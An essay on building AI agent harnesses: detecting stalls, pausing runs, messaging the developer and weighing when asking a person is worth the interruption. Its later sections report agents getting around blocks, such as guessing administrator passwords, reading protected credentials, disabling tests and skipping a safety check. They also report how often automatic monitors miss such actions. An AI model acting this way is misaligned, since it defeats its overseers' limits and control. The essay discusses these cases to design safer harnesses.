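Here fⱼ is 1 if call j fails in the expected way and 0 otherwise, so one successful call resets the count. They require three failures because their temporary version of the fault clears after two. Text without a tool call neither raises nor resets the count. The stall counter should work the same way. Otherwise, an agent could clear it by announcing a new plan.

### One limit for all the measures

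*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists thirty decisions that go into a harness, each on a "card" with a rule that a developer can test. The cards draw mainly on Crewroom, a private harness that Joshi both built and assessed, so they reflect one engineer's experience rather than measurements across products.

The card on guards for weak models requires every guard to act at most a stated number of times and to show the person its real count. Crewroom, for instance, asks again at most twice after an empty reply from most kinds of model. Even bounded guards can make more attempts than the developer intended if one runs inside another. When every request failed because the service was overloaded, Crewroom sent 18 requests, but the screen never showed a count above two. An inner routine tried three times, and an outer one ran it six times.

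The same could happen if the recovery prompt, the block and the model switch each had its own counter. A single stall counter avoids this. The harness also has to save the counter with the run, or each pause would restore the full allowance. OpenRouter does this with its limit on model switches.

An answer from the person resets the stall counter because it gives the agent new input. The harness therefore needs a separate limit on questions, or the agent could keep asking one after every four stalls.

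### What a pause requires

To keep new actions from starting during a pause, the harness has to check for the pause before every tool call and every request to the model. If it checks only once per step and a response contains three tool calls, it can start the second and third after the pause has begun.

The harness must let running calls finish, or stop them and confirm that they have stopped. Joshi tested this by pressing Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately recorded the command as aborted before completion, but in all three trials the command ran to the end. A person who reads that record could repeat work that the command has already done.

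The harness then saves everything it needs to continue:

- the record of the run, including the task and every result so far
- the state of the files, or a copy of them
- the stall counter, the fingerprints and the remaining budget
- the question, with an identifier so that a late answer can't apply to a different question

The harness also has to avoid repeating a side effect when the run resumes. Joshi's rule is to log a call that has side effects before it starts, and to log its result before showing it to anyone. If the harness crashes in between, the log contains a call without a result. On resuming, the harness tells the model that the outcome is unknown and that it must check before repeating the call. For example, an agent that was sending an email would look in the sent folder before sending it again.

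### Saved interrupts in LangGraph

In LangGraph, a developer builds an agent as a graph whose nodes are functions. Calling `interrupt()` inside a node pauses the run. According to LangChain's documentation, LangGraph saves the graph's state through a component called a checkpointer, passes the question to the calling program and waits indefinitely. The program resumes the run with `Command(resume=...)` and the same thread identifier, and `interrupt()` then returns the person's answer.

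The saved state survives a restart only if the checkpointer writes it to durable storage, such as a database. It also doesn't record the line at which the node stopped, so on resuming, LangGraph runs the whole node again from its beginning:

```
def ask_developer(state):
    send_email(state["report"])            # runs again on resume
    answer = interrupt(state["question"])  # the run pauses here
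    return {"answer": answer}
```

Code before the interrupt runs again when the run resumes, so the developer can get one email when the run pauses and a second after answering the first. To prevent this, LangChain recommends putting side effects after the interrupt or in a separate node, or making them idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question on LangChain's forum, the developer Setu objects that splitting nodes this way feels like ceremony forced by the software. Setu found an internal flag that turns on when a node resumes, but it also turns on when LangGraph retries a failed node. Splitting the node is more work, but it doesn't depend on such a flag.

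LangGraph's `interrupt()` pauses a run by raising an exception, the mechanism programs use to signal errors. Many harnesses catch every error from a tool and pass it to the model as an observation. If a tool calls `interrupt()` in such a harness, the harness catches the pause as well, and the run continues without asking anyone.

The facts an agent relies on can also change during a pause. LangChain advises rereading prices, stock levels and policies after a long wait, before any action that depends on them. For the coding agent, the harness can hash the source files when the run resumes. If the files have changed during the pause, it should discard the stored test results.

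### The message to the developer

The developer may have started the run hours ago and read none of its record. For the coding agent, the message could read:

```
Paused at step 20 of 100 after four stalls without progress.

GOAL
Make test_dates pass by repairing the function that reads dates.

WHAT KEPT HAPPENING
"pytest tests" ran four times in steps 10 to 13, each time with
  time data '07/10/2026' does not match format '%Y-%m-%d'

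Since then, the agent has tried both date orders. With the day first (steps 15-16 and 19-20), the second check fails because it requires 10 July. With the month first (steps 17-18), the first check fails because it requires 7 October.

WHAT HAS CHANGED
dates.py now reads the day first. No other source file has
changed, and nothing has left this machine. A copy of the
project from step 15 is available.

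QUESTION
Does 07/10/2026 mean 7 October or 10 July?
After your answer, the agent will correct the function and the
check that contradicts it.

[7 October] [10 July] [Other instructions] [Take over] [End run]

Without an answer by 18:00, the run ends and the files stay as
they are now. Full record: run 4127.
```

Two proposals list similar information to include in a handoff. *A2H* calls for the reason, the context and the input the person must supply. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a design in which a second agent watches the first for signs of failure, adds the original request, any partial results and what triggered the handoff.

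Agents that write such messages themselves often don't make clear what they have already done. Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave eight models a tool named `escalate_to_human`, which ends the run and files a ticket. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets from runs that needed outside help. Nearly all the tickets fully described the obstacle (99.7%), the help needed (100%) and the condition for resuming (99.6%), but 35.7% left the agent's progress or the state of its testing partly unclear.

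No person tried to act on the tickets. Terra, which rated them, was also one of the eight models that wrote them. Its own tickets had the highest share of sufficient ratings, at 92.1%, though it wasn't shown which model had written each ticket. The ratings are still a good reason for the harness to use its own log and file hashes to fill in the section on changes.

Short notes can also omit a crucial detail. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studied notes that one coding agent leaves for another. Some left out the exact test command or a warning, and some successors trusted a wrong interpretation instead of checking the files. In one case, the successor solved the task with the raw record but not with either kind of summary. Useful evidence can also be hard to find in a raw record, so the message to the developer quotes the command and the errors and only refers to the full record.

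The agent should ask a question that the developer can answer without investigating. Asking "How should I proceed?" would hand the developer the whole problem. The date question takes a few seconds to answer, and either answer determines what the agent does next.

### How the answer returns to the agent

Each kind of answer needs a different change to the harness or to the record that the model reads:

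| Answer | What the harness does | What the model reads next |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Adds it to the task | "07/10/2026 means 7 October" |
| A changed task | Replaces the old goal and updates the progress measure | The new task, with a note that it replaces the old one |
| Permission | Allows the named action only | "You may edit test_dates.py for this repair" |
| A refusal | Keeps the action blocked | "The developer refused this. It was not performed" |
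| Taking over | Stops the agent while the person works, then compares the files | A list of what the person changed |
| Ending the run | Records the reason and keeps the files | Nothing |

If the agent asked through a tool such as `report_blocked`, the harness returns the person's answer as the result of that call. If the harness sent the question without such a call, it adds the answer to the record as a user message.

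This choice can matter when the harness later compresses the history. Joshi found that Crewroom keeps the person's typed messages word for word but treats a clicked option as a tool result, which the summary drops. The coding agent could therefore lose the information that 7 October was correct and ask again. To avoid this, the harness can attach the answer to the task.

A refusal needs precise wording because a bare "denied" can lead the agent to try the same thing another way. Under Joshi's rule, the text must state who refused and that the action did not take place. If the question expired without an answer, the text should state that nobody refused, since asking again may be appropriate.

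Free-text answers need checking before they reach the agent. LangGraph can check an answer against a schema, which describes the expected fields and types, and the program can ask again if the answer doesn't fit. A schema would reject "yes" as a reply to the date question, but it wouldn't detect that a developer had clicked the wrong date.

### Attended and unattended runs

A person watching a run can notice a stall before the detector flags it. Joshi counted how turns ended in about three weeks of logs from one person's use of Crewroom. A turn runs from a message that starts work until the harness gives control back. The logs contained 320 completed turns, 40 that the person stopped, three that reached the step limit and one that the loop guard stopped. They don't record why the person stopped the 40 turns, so it is unknown how many were stalls.

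The person's messages also affect what counts as repetition. If the developer writes "I've restarted the database, try again", the next identical test run isn't part of the old loop. In interactive use, an older version of OpenHands therefore checks only the events since the last user message. In headless use, where a program runs the agent with nobody present, it checks the whole history. OpenHands' current documentation describes only the first rule, but the two rules cover almost the same events in a headless run with a single message at the start.

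If the detector checks only recent events, a user who types "continue" after every stall clears its history each time, even though the message contains nothing new. A recovery prompt could do the same if the harness stored it as a user message. The stall counter shouldn't reset in either case.

Joshi's related card on who is watching requires the harness to decide for each turn whether a person is present, based on whether a person wrote the message that started the turn. If the harness marked the whole conversation as attended, a scheduled task at 3 a.m. would count as attended because someone typed a message the previous afternoon. The harness must also not count its own reminders as messages from a person.

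In an unattended turn, the card requires the harness to immediately refuse anything that would need approval and to explain that nobody is there. Crewroom did this in Joshi's tests. The rule works well for a single risky action, because the agent can often continue without taking that action. A stalled agent cannot continue, so in an unattended run the harness should save the state, send the question to wherever the person will see it and release the machine.

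### When nobody answers

Waiting forever keeps any program from answering in the person's place, but an unanswered question can leave a customer's order half processed or hold up other work that needs the same files. Of the five harnesses whose approval requests Joshi could observe, four wait without a limit, as LangGraph does. Joshi also describes waiting with one reminder, and denying the request after a timeout.

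*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent ask a question with fixed options and a default that applies if nobody answers in time. In its example, a support agent is helping a customer who has two active orders but mentions cancelling only one. A sensible default would be to cancel that order, because the agent can still cancel the other one later.

A default is safe only if the agent already has permission for it and the person can undo it. The agent must never treat silence as permission to delete data or spend money. For the coding agent, "7 October" would be a poor default even though the edit is easy to reverse. If that date is wrong, the test still passes, the run looks successful, and the software misreads dates up to the twelfth of each month. The message therefore makes ending the run and reporting the open question the default.

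After the deadline, the harness has to withdraw the question. Otherwise, a developer who answers the next morning could trigger edits in a project that has since changed. If an answer arrives late, the harness can check the files and then use the answer to start a new run from the saved state.

### Aborting, returning partial work or continuing

Instead of pausing, the harness can let the agent continue until its budget runs out. Chen, Zhao and colleagues studied this in runs where only outside help could remove the obstacle, such as a read-only source folder. Their agents had enough evidence of the obstacle after 7.5 steps on average but made another 38.9 tool calls, and 34.0% of the runs reached the 80-step limit. In 3.9% of the runs, the agent also attempted something unsafe after it had enough evidence, such as guessing an administrator password, reading protected credentials or disabling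 a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 18.0% of its runs.

With the escalation tool and instructions for using it, the agents made only 17.5 further calls. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe attempts after the evidence fell to 0.7%. These agents were blocked and didn't always repeat themselves, so the figures may differ for agents stuck in loops. But they do show that a stuck agent left running can make unsafe attempts as well as waste tokens.

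An agent that asks for help can finish its task only if someone then provides that help. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a script removed the obstacle whenever the agent asked for help properly. In one of the two conditions, the harness also pointed out the accumulated evidence and offered a ticket it had partly filled in. With these additions, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of blocked runs, compared with 16.3% without them, and completed 21.8%, compared with 7.6%. The script always supplied the right remedy immediately, which a developer might not do.

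Asking too early can turn a success into a failure. In ten runs, agents with the escalation tool gave up without repairing anything, although the connection would have returned after two failed calls. This is a reason to try less disruptive measures, including an ordinary retry, before pausing the run.

Returning partial work is better than pausing if the work is useful as it stands and nobody is available. In the same benchmark, agents could finish with `verified=false` and a reason, for instance when they had repaired the code but couldn't read the tests. The coding agent could return its day-first version this way. The program that receives it has to check the flag as well as whether the agent has finished, or it would treat that version as a completed repair.

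Aborting takes the least effort and suits tasks that are easy to repeat, such as one web search among hundreds. The harness should still keep the files and send the same report, without the question.

Joshi's card on endings requires the harness to record exactly one reason whenever a turn ends and to show that reason unless the agent finished normally. Joshi found that Crewroom, whose main function has 62 exits, broke this rule when a model's reply cut off without a completion signal. It stored the reply as a finished answer. If a harness did the same with stalled runs, the developer would see the coding agent's run listed as a success and have no reason to open it.

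## When asking a person is worth the interruption

If the harness pauses too early, it interrupts the developer over a stall that the agent could have resolved, but if it waits too long, the agent keeps making attempts that have almost no chance of working. A developer can set the limit on stalls by weighing the unnecessary interruptions against the wasted attempts.

### A rule for one more attempt

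Suppose that another automatic attempt costs c in model calls and machine time, and causes harm worth d on average, for instance by damaging files. It ends the stall with probability p. Asking the developer costs H, in working time and delay. If the harness asks now, the cost is H. If it tries first and asks only after a failure, the expected cost is

c + d + (1 − p)H

This is less than H when

c + d < pH

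An attempt is therefore worth making if it costs less than it saves in interruptions on average.

The rule is a simplified illustration with invented figures. Say an attempt costs $0.40 including the expected harm. An interruption takes ten minutes of a developer whose time costs $60 an hour, so H is $10. Each failure makes it more likely that the stall is a hard one, so p falls:

| Attempt | p | Saves on average (pH) | Costs (c + d) | Worth making |
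|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | $3.00 | $0.40 | Yes |
| Second | 0.10 | $1.00 | $0.40 | Yes |
| Third | 0.03 | $0.30 | $0.40 | No |

The harness should make two attempts and then ask a person, which costs $6.98 on average. Asking immediately would cost $10, and making all three attempts would cost $7.04. The third attempt adds only six cents on average, but twenty attempts with no chance of success would add $8 to every run that makes them.

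Because the rule accounts for only the next attempt, it can send the task to a person too soon when a weak measure comes before a strong one. Suppose the recovery prompt has failed, blocking the call has a 3% chance of working and switching models has a 30% chance. Under the rule, the agent would ask a person before trying the block. But trying both measures before asking costs $7.58 on average, and trying only the model switch costs $7.40. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which derives a threshold for passing a task to a stronger model, finds a similar gap in simulations between a rule that looks one step ahead and the best possible rule.

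The hardest number to get is p. A developer can count how often each measure led to progress in earlier runs, but some of those runs would have recovered anyway. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) measured how often a robot succeeded without the help it had requested. The robot's control model could request help from another model, Astra. The researchers returned to states where it had made a request and let it continue alone, five times from each. On one set of tasks, it had requested help in 38% of episodes, but it succeeded alone in 95.79% of trials from its first request, so most of those requests were unnecessary. The developer of a coding agent could run the same test from saved copies of the project if the run hadn't already changed anything outside the project.

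### When the person can't help, answers late or gets a false alarm

The rule assumes that the developer's answer always ends the stall. Suppose instead that it does so with probability q, and that the run otherwise fails at a loss of V. Asking then costs H + (1 − q)V, and another attempt is worth making if

c + d < p[H + (1 − q)V]

With q = 0.5 and V = $30, the bracket is $25, so the third attempt saves $0.75 on average and is now worth its $0.40 cost. Asking is still better than giving up, which costs $30, but if q were below one third, giving up would cost less. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) builds this consideration into a robot's decision with a model that estimates the outcome with and without help, and accounts for the operator's expertise and whether help is likely to improve progress.

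A slow answer raises H. If a stalled run costs $5 for every hour it waits and the developer replies after ten hours, H is $60, and even an attempt with a 1% chance of success is worth $0.40. After sending the question, the harness can keep trying on a copy of the project and withdraw the question if an attempt succeeds. This works only if the attempts are harmless, and it doesn't save the developer any attention if they have already read the question.

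False alarms are a reason to make at least one recovery attempt before asking a person, because the attempt is also an inexpensive test of whether the agent has stalled. Suppose that 38% of alarms are false, as with IBM's hybrid detector, and that an agent that hasn't stalled makes progress in nine out of ten trial periods. The chance of progress after the recovery prompt is then 53%, compared with 30% if every alarm were real. After two trials without progress, the chance that the alarm was false falls to about 1%. A third attempt would save $0.38 on average, still slightly less than it costs.

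### Evidence that help improves results

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a version of Magentic-One in which the user joins the team of agents. The directing agent can hand the user a step of the plan, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. To measure the value of help, the researchers replaced the user with a language model and ran 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files. The simulated user used the same model as the agents, GPT-4o, but also had a human-written plan for each task. Success rose from 30.3% without a user to 51.9% with one, although the system asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

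Help during a stall can't account for that whole gain. A rise of 21.6 points is about 35 tasks, but the system asked for help in about 16. The simulated user also commented on the plan before the work began and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agents had produced none. The human-written plan often contained the correct answer, and the simulated user gave it away in 6% of the tasks that the agents answered themselves, even after the researchers had tuned the instructions to prevent leaks. With a more capable model as the user and no such plan, success was 42.6%. That comparison is less open to leaks, but it measures the benefit of a better model, which a harness could also get by switching models.

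In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) tested a Minecraft agent that first tries to correct itself when it fails a subtask, and asks a human expert for help only after more than three failures in a row. A subtask fails when it exceeds a step limit. The researchers chose the three-failure threshold by weighing success against the burden on the expert. They report that success increased by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on the hardest ones, where the agent working alone had succeeded only 10% of the time.

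Minecraft suits this method because one sentence from someone who knows the game can end a stall. An agent that hasn't learned that digging down is the best way to find stone may search the surface indefinitely. The system also passed the expert's replies through a model trained to generate follow-up questions and a corrected plan, so the replies don't account for the whole gain.

More human involvement isn't always better. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in six kinds of work with different degrees of human participation. When a person worked with the agent as an equal partner, they recovered up to 65.4% of the tasks the agent had failed alone. Giving the person more control brought smaller gains and sometimes made results worse. In one example, an airline's agent had to rebook a customer on the cheapest economy flights. Alone, it kept the original business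 cabin and changed the booking without authorisation. As an equal partner, it asked about the cabin and got the booking right. When the customer led the work, the booking was also right but took 50% more turns.

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) found that real developers were also more likely to resolve an issue if they took part regularly and gave the agent expert knowledge. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes that study as an observation of 19 developers using the coding tool Cursor. Some handed over the whole task, while others divided it into subtasks with the agent. Nobody assigned developers to a way of working, so the successful ones may simply have been more skilled. The developers were also following the work as it happened, unlike a developer who answers a question about an unattended run.

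None of these experiments compares an agent that asks a person after a detected stall with the same agent continuing alone. They support the assumption that people can supply useful information, but they don't provide a value of q for the cost rule.

### Alarm fatigue and automatic approval

People pay less attention to alarms when most of them require no action. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this alarm fatigue. They have long studied it in hospitals, where nurses may hear so many harmless alarms that they don't respond to a serious one.

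Most of the evidence for coding agents concerns permission prompts, in which the agent asks before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless and approving them is correct, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

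An experiment in the second article tests their attention more directly. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

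The testers may have been less careful than usual, because a mistake in the test environment couldn't damage their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the article explains why the company was replacing most permission prompts with the automatic check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the article, Willison (2026) agrees that people tire of confirming actions. He also points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands and would like more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

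A question about a stall may get more attention than a permission prompt, because it comes less often and needs a real decision. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. But if questions about stalls become frequent, or most are false alarms, developers may start clicking the first button without reading.

The automatic measures therefore also reduce how often the developer is interrupted. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 runs a day, the hybrid detector raised 282 alarms a day, 196 of them false. Suppose the three automatic measures succeed with the probabilities in the cost table and healthy agents again make progress in nine out of ten trials. A person would then receive about 53 questions a day, almost all about real stalls.

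The cost rule leaves out the effect of one interruption on the next. A needless question takes ten minutes of a developer's time and makes a careful answer to the next question less likely, so the true H is higher than that time alone. A company can track how quickly people answer and how often their answers restart progress. If answers get faster over several weeks but restart progress less often, the harness is probably asking too often.

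### Stronger models

If better models stall less often, a detector might seem to do little except interrupt them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports that the company's staff stepped in 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Rarer stalls also lower a detector's precision.

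A better model also has a higher p in the cost rule, so the harness should make more attempts before it asks a person. A threshold set for last year's model may well be too strict for this year's, and a developer who keeps it will interrupt agents that were about to recover.

But a better model can't work out a fact that only the developer knows, such as which of two dates the coding agent's test should expect. In such a stall, p stays near zero. As models resolve more of the other stalls themselves, those that need a person will make up a larger share of what remains. People also give better models harder work, and Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. These are reasons to keep the detector and adjust it for each new model.

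### Leaving the decision to the model

The model could also decide when to ask. It has more information about the task than a counter does, and it can ask before wasting any steps. Claude Code already stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. In Anthropic's sample, 35% of these stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 12% requested missing credentials or access. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

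Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether models know when to ask. They took 300 software and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements. The agent usually had to start work before it could notice a gap. It had a tool called `ask_human`, behind which a language model returned the missing information if the question matched a gap, and the words "irrelevant question" otherwise. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

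| Model | Database, all information given | Database, agent must ask | Software, all information given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop looks large partly because an agent had to close every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of closing each gap will close all four in only 13% of runs. The share of gaps closed is a fairer measure, but it was also low. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 61.2% in the database tasks and 34.6% in the software tasks, while GPT-5.4 closed 22.7% and 27.0%. Many questions were also useless. In the software tasks, only 26.3% of Claude's questions matched a gap.

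Agents can also ask too much. Purwar and Choudhary (2026) found in *MM-tau-p²* that agents in simulated customer support requested nearly all the clarifications they needed, but also many they didn't. Whether an agent asks too little or too much seems to depend on the model, the task and the instructions.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied the decision itself. A model made a prediction, for example whether a lender had approved a loan, and then either acted on it or passed the case to a person. If a wrong action costs w and a person's time costs l, acting is worthwhile when (1 − p)w < l, where p is the chance that the prediction is right. The model should therefore act only if

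p > 1 − l/w

If an error is four times as bad as an interruption, a model should ask a person when its chance of being right is below 75%. The researchers told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, and found the accuracy at which the model handed half the cases to a person. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. Model size didn't predict the threshold. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition that the researchers examined.

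Stating the costs helped mainly when the model also reasoned at length. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without the costs, 63.9% with them, and 78.8% with both the costs and extended reasoning. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini from 64.7% to 87.1%. Each case was a single decision, and the prompt included an accuracy figure, which a stalled agent doesn't have.

Training can improve a model's judgement about when to ask a person. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions, and it also completed more tasks. Until a developer has tested this judgement in their own agent, a fixed limit in the harness is a sensible backup. The limit takes effect only if the model hasn't asked for help before reaching it.

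The limit doesn't catch everything that *HiL-Bench* measures, though. An agent that fills a gap with a confident guess still makes progress by all the harness's measures, then delivers the wrong result. No stall detector will flag that run, so the model's willingness to ask still matters.

### Joining a run that nobody has followed

A developer who returns after several hours may know too little about the run to help. In *Magentic-UI*'s study of twelve users, some found it easy to resume a task because the system summarised what it had done, but others struggled. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". Two participants asked for a summary of each task's current state.

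But the developer rarely needs the whole record. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people who worked with a coding agent typically started from the conversation, used an overview to find the relevant part and read only that part in detail. One participant also valued being able to ask about the agent's current state without stopping it. To answer the coding agent's date question, the developer needs to see two error messages and know what the date means. A stall caused by a design mistake forty steps earlier takes much longer to understand, so H should include that reading time.

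Pausing a stalled run gives up only the chance of a late recovery, since the run isn't doing useful work. Some users still object to the pause, because they expect an agent to work unattended. A user in the *Magentic-UI* study made nearly the opposite complaint, that watching the agent all the time "defeats the whole purpose". Many participants wanted to run tasks in the background, and several felt more comfortable doing so because the system would involve them when necessary.

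Experienced users of Claude Code give the agent more autonomy but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for the few actions that go wrong instead of approving every one. Asking them a question after the agent stalls fits that way of working.

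The timing of questions matters too. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes a web agent that stops for the user only when a model predicts the user would probably intervene. Users rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier version that had the same underlying agent but allowed intervention at every step. The result is preliminary and measures satisfaction rather than completed tasks.

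A pause overnight can delay a task by hours. An agent that stops at 1 a.m. waits seven hours if the developer starts work at 8 a.m. The harness can use that time for another task from the queue, or for parts of the same task that don't depend on the answer.

### When permission is the obstacle

Some stalls happen because a person or a rule has blocked something the agent tried to do. Suppose the harness protects `test_dates.py` and blocks the coding agent from editing the check that expects 10 July. An ordinary recovery prompt then tells the agent to do something different, and the agent can obey by configuring the test program to skip that check. The test run ends without a failure, but the agent has got around a limit it should have respected.

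Anthropic describes agents doing similar things in practice. One hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another retried a failed deployment with a setting that skipped the safety check. Anthropic attributes such actions to eagerness to finish the user's task, and a message urging the agent to find another way encourages that eagerness.

A model's persistence adds to the risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models would stop at a restriction and return to the user, but a model built for long tasks often kept trying, including by looking for ways around the restriction. OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It later added a monitor that examines the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who can let the run continue if the alarm was false.

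Refusals change two terms in the cost rule. The harm d rises because an attempt may succeed by doing something forbidden. If c + d is greater than H, no value of p justifies another attempt. The true p is also lower than an estimate from the logs. Only the person who controls a permission can grant it, so many apparent recoveries after a refusal may be cases where the agent got around it. A developer who counts these as successes will set the harness to retry even more often.

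Both changes favour asking at once, but Anthropic chose a slightly more tolerant rule for Claude Code's automatic check. When the check blocks an action, the model is told why and instructed to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the harness stops the model and asks the user. This keeps false alarms from interrupting the user. The check wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions, and the model usually needs one retry after a wrong block.

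The tolerance is reasonable only if the next attempt really is safer. In a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the check missed 17%. If an agent made three such attempts and the errors were independent, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The harness should therefore allow a new approach to the task but not a new approach to the forbidden action. The type of obstacle determines what the agent may still try:

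| Obstacle | What the agent may still try | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic check blocks an action | A safer action within its permissions | After a few refusals |
| A person refuses an action | Work that doesn't need the action | At once, if no such work remains |
| A login or access right is missing | The login assigned to this task | At once, if that login fails |
| A folder is read-only | A folder the task already allows | At once, if the task requires the protected folder |

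The harness can recognise many of these cases from an error code, a "permission denied" message or its own record of refusals. It should then replace the general recovery prompt with a narrower one:

```
The harness refused your edit to test_dates.py. This run may not
change that file.

Do not change what the test checks by any other means, such as
copying the file, skipping a check or changing the test settings.

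Continue with work that does not depend on this edit. If none is
left, call report_blocked and explain why you need the change.
```

The message doesn't enforce anything, so the harness has to keep the file and the test settings protected. If the agent reports that it is blocked, the harness should skip the remaining automatic measures, because a stronger model isn't allowed to edit the file either and may be better at getting around the protection. If nobody is available to ask, Claude Code ends the run. The coding agent's harness can do the same after saving the work so far, and the developer can decide the next morning whether the agent may edit the test.
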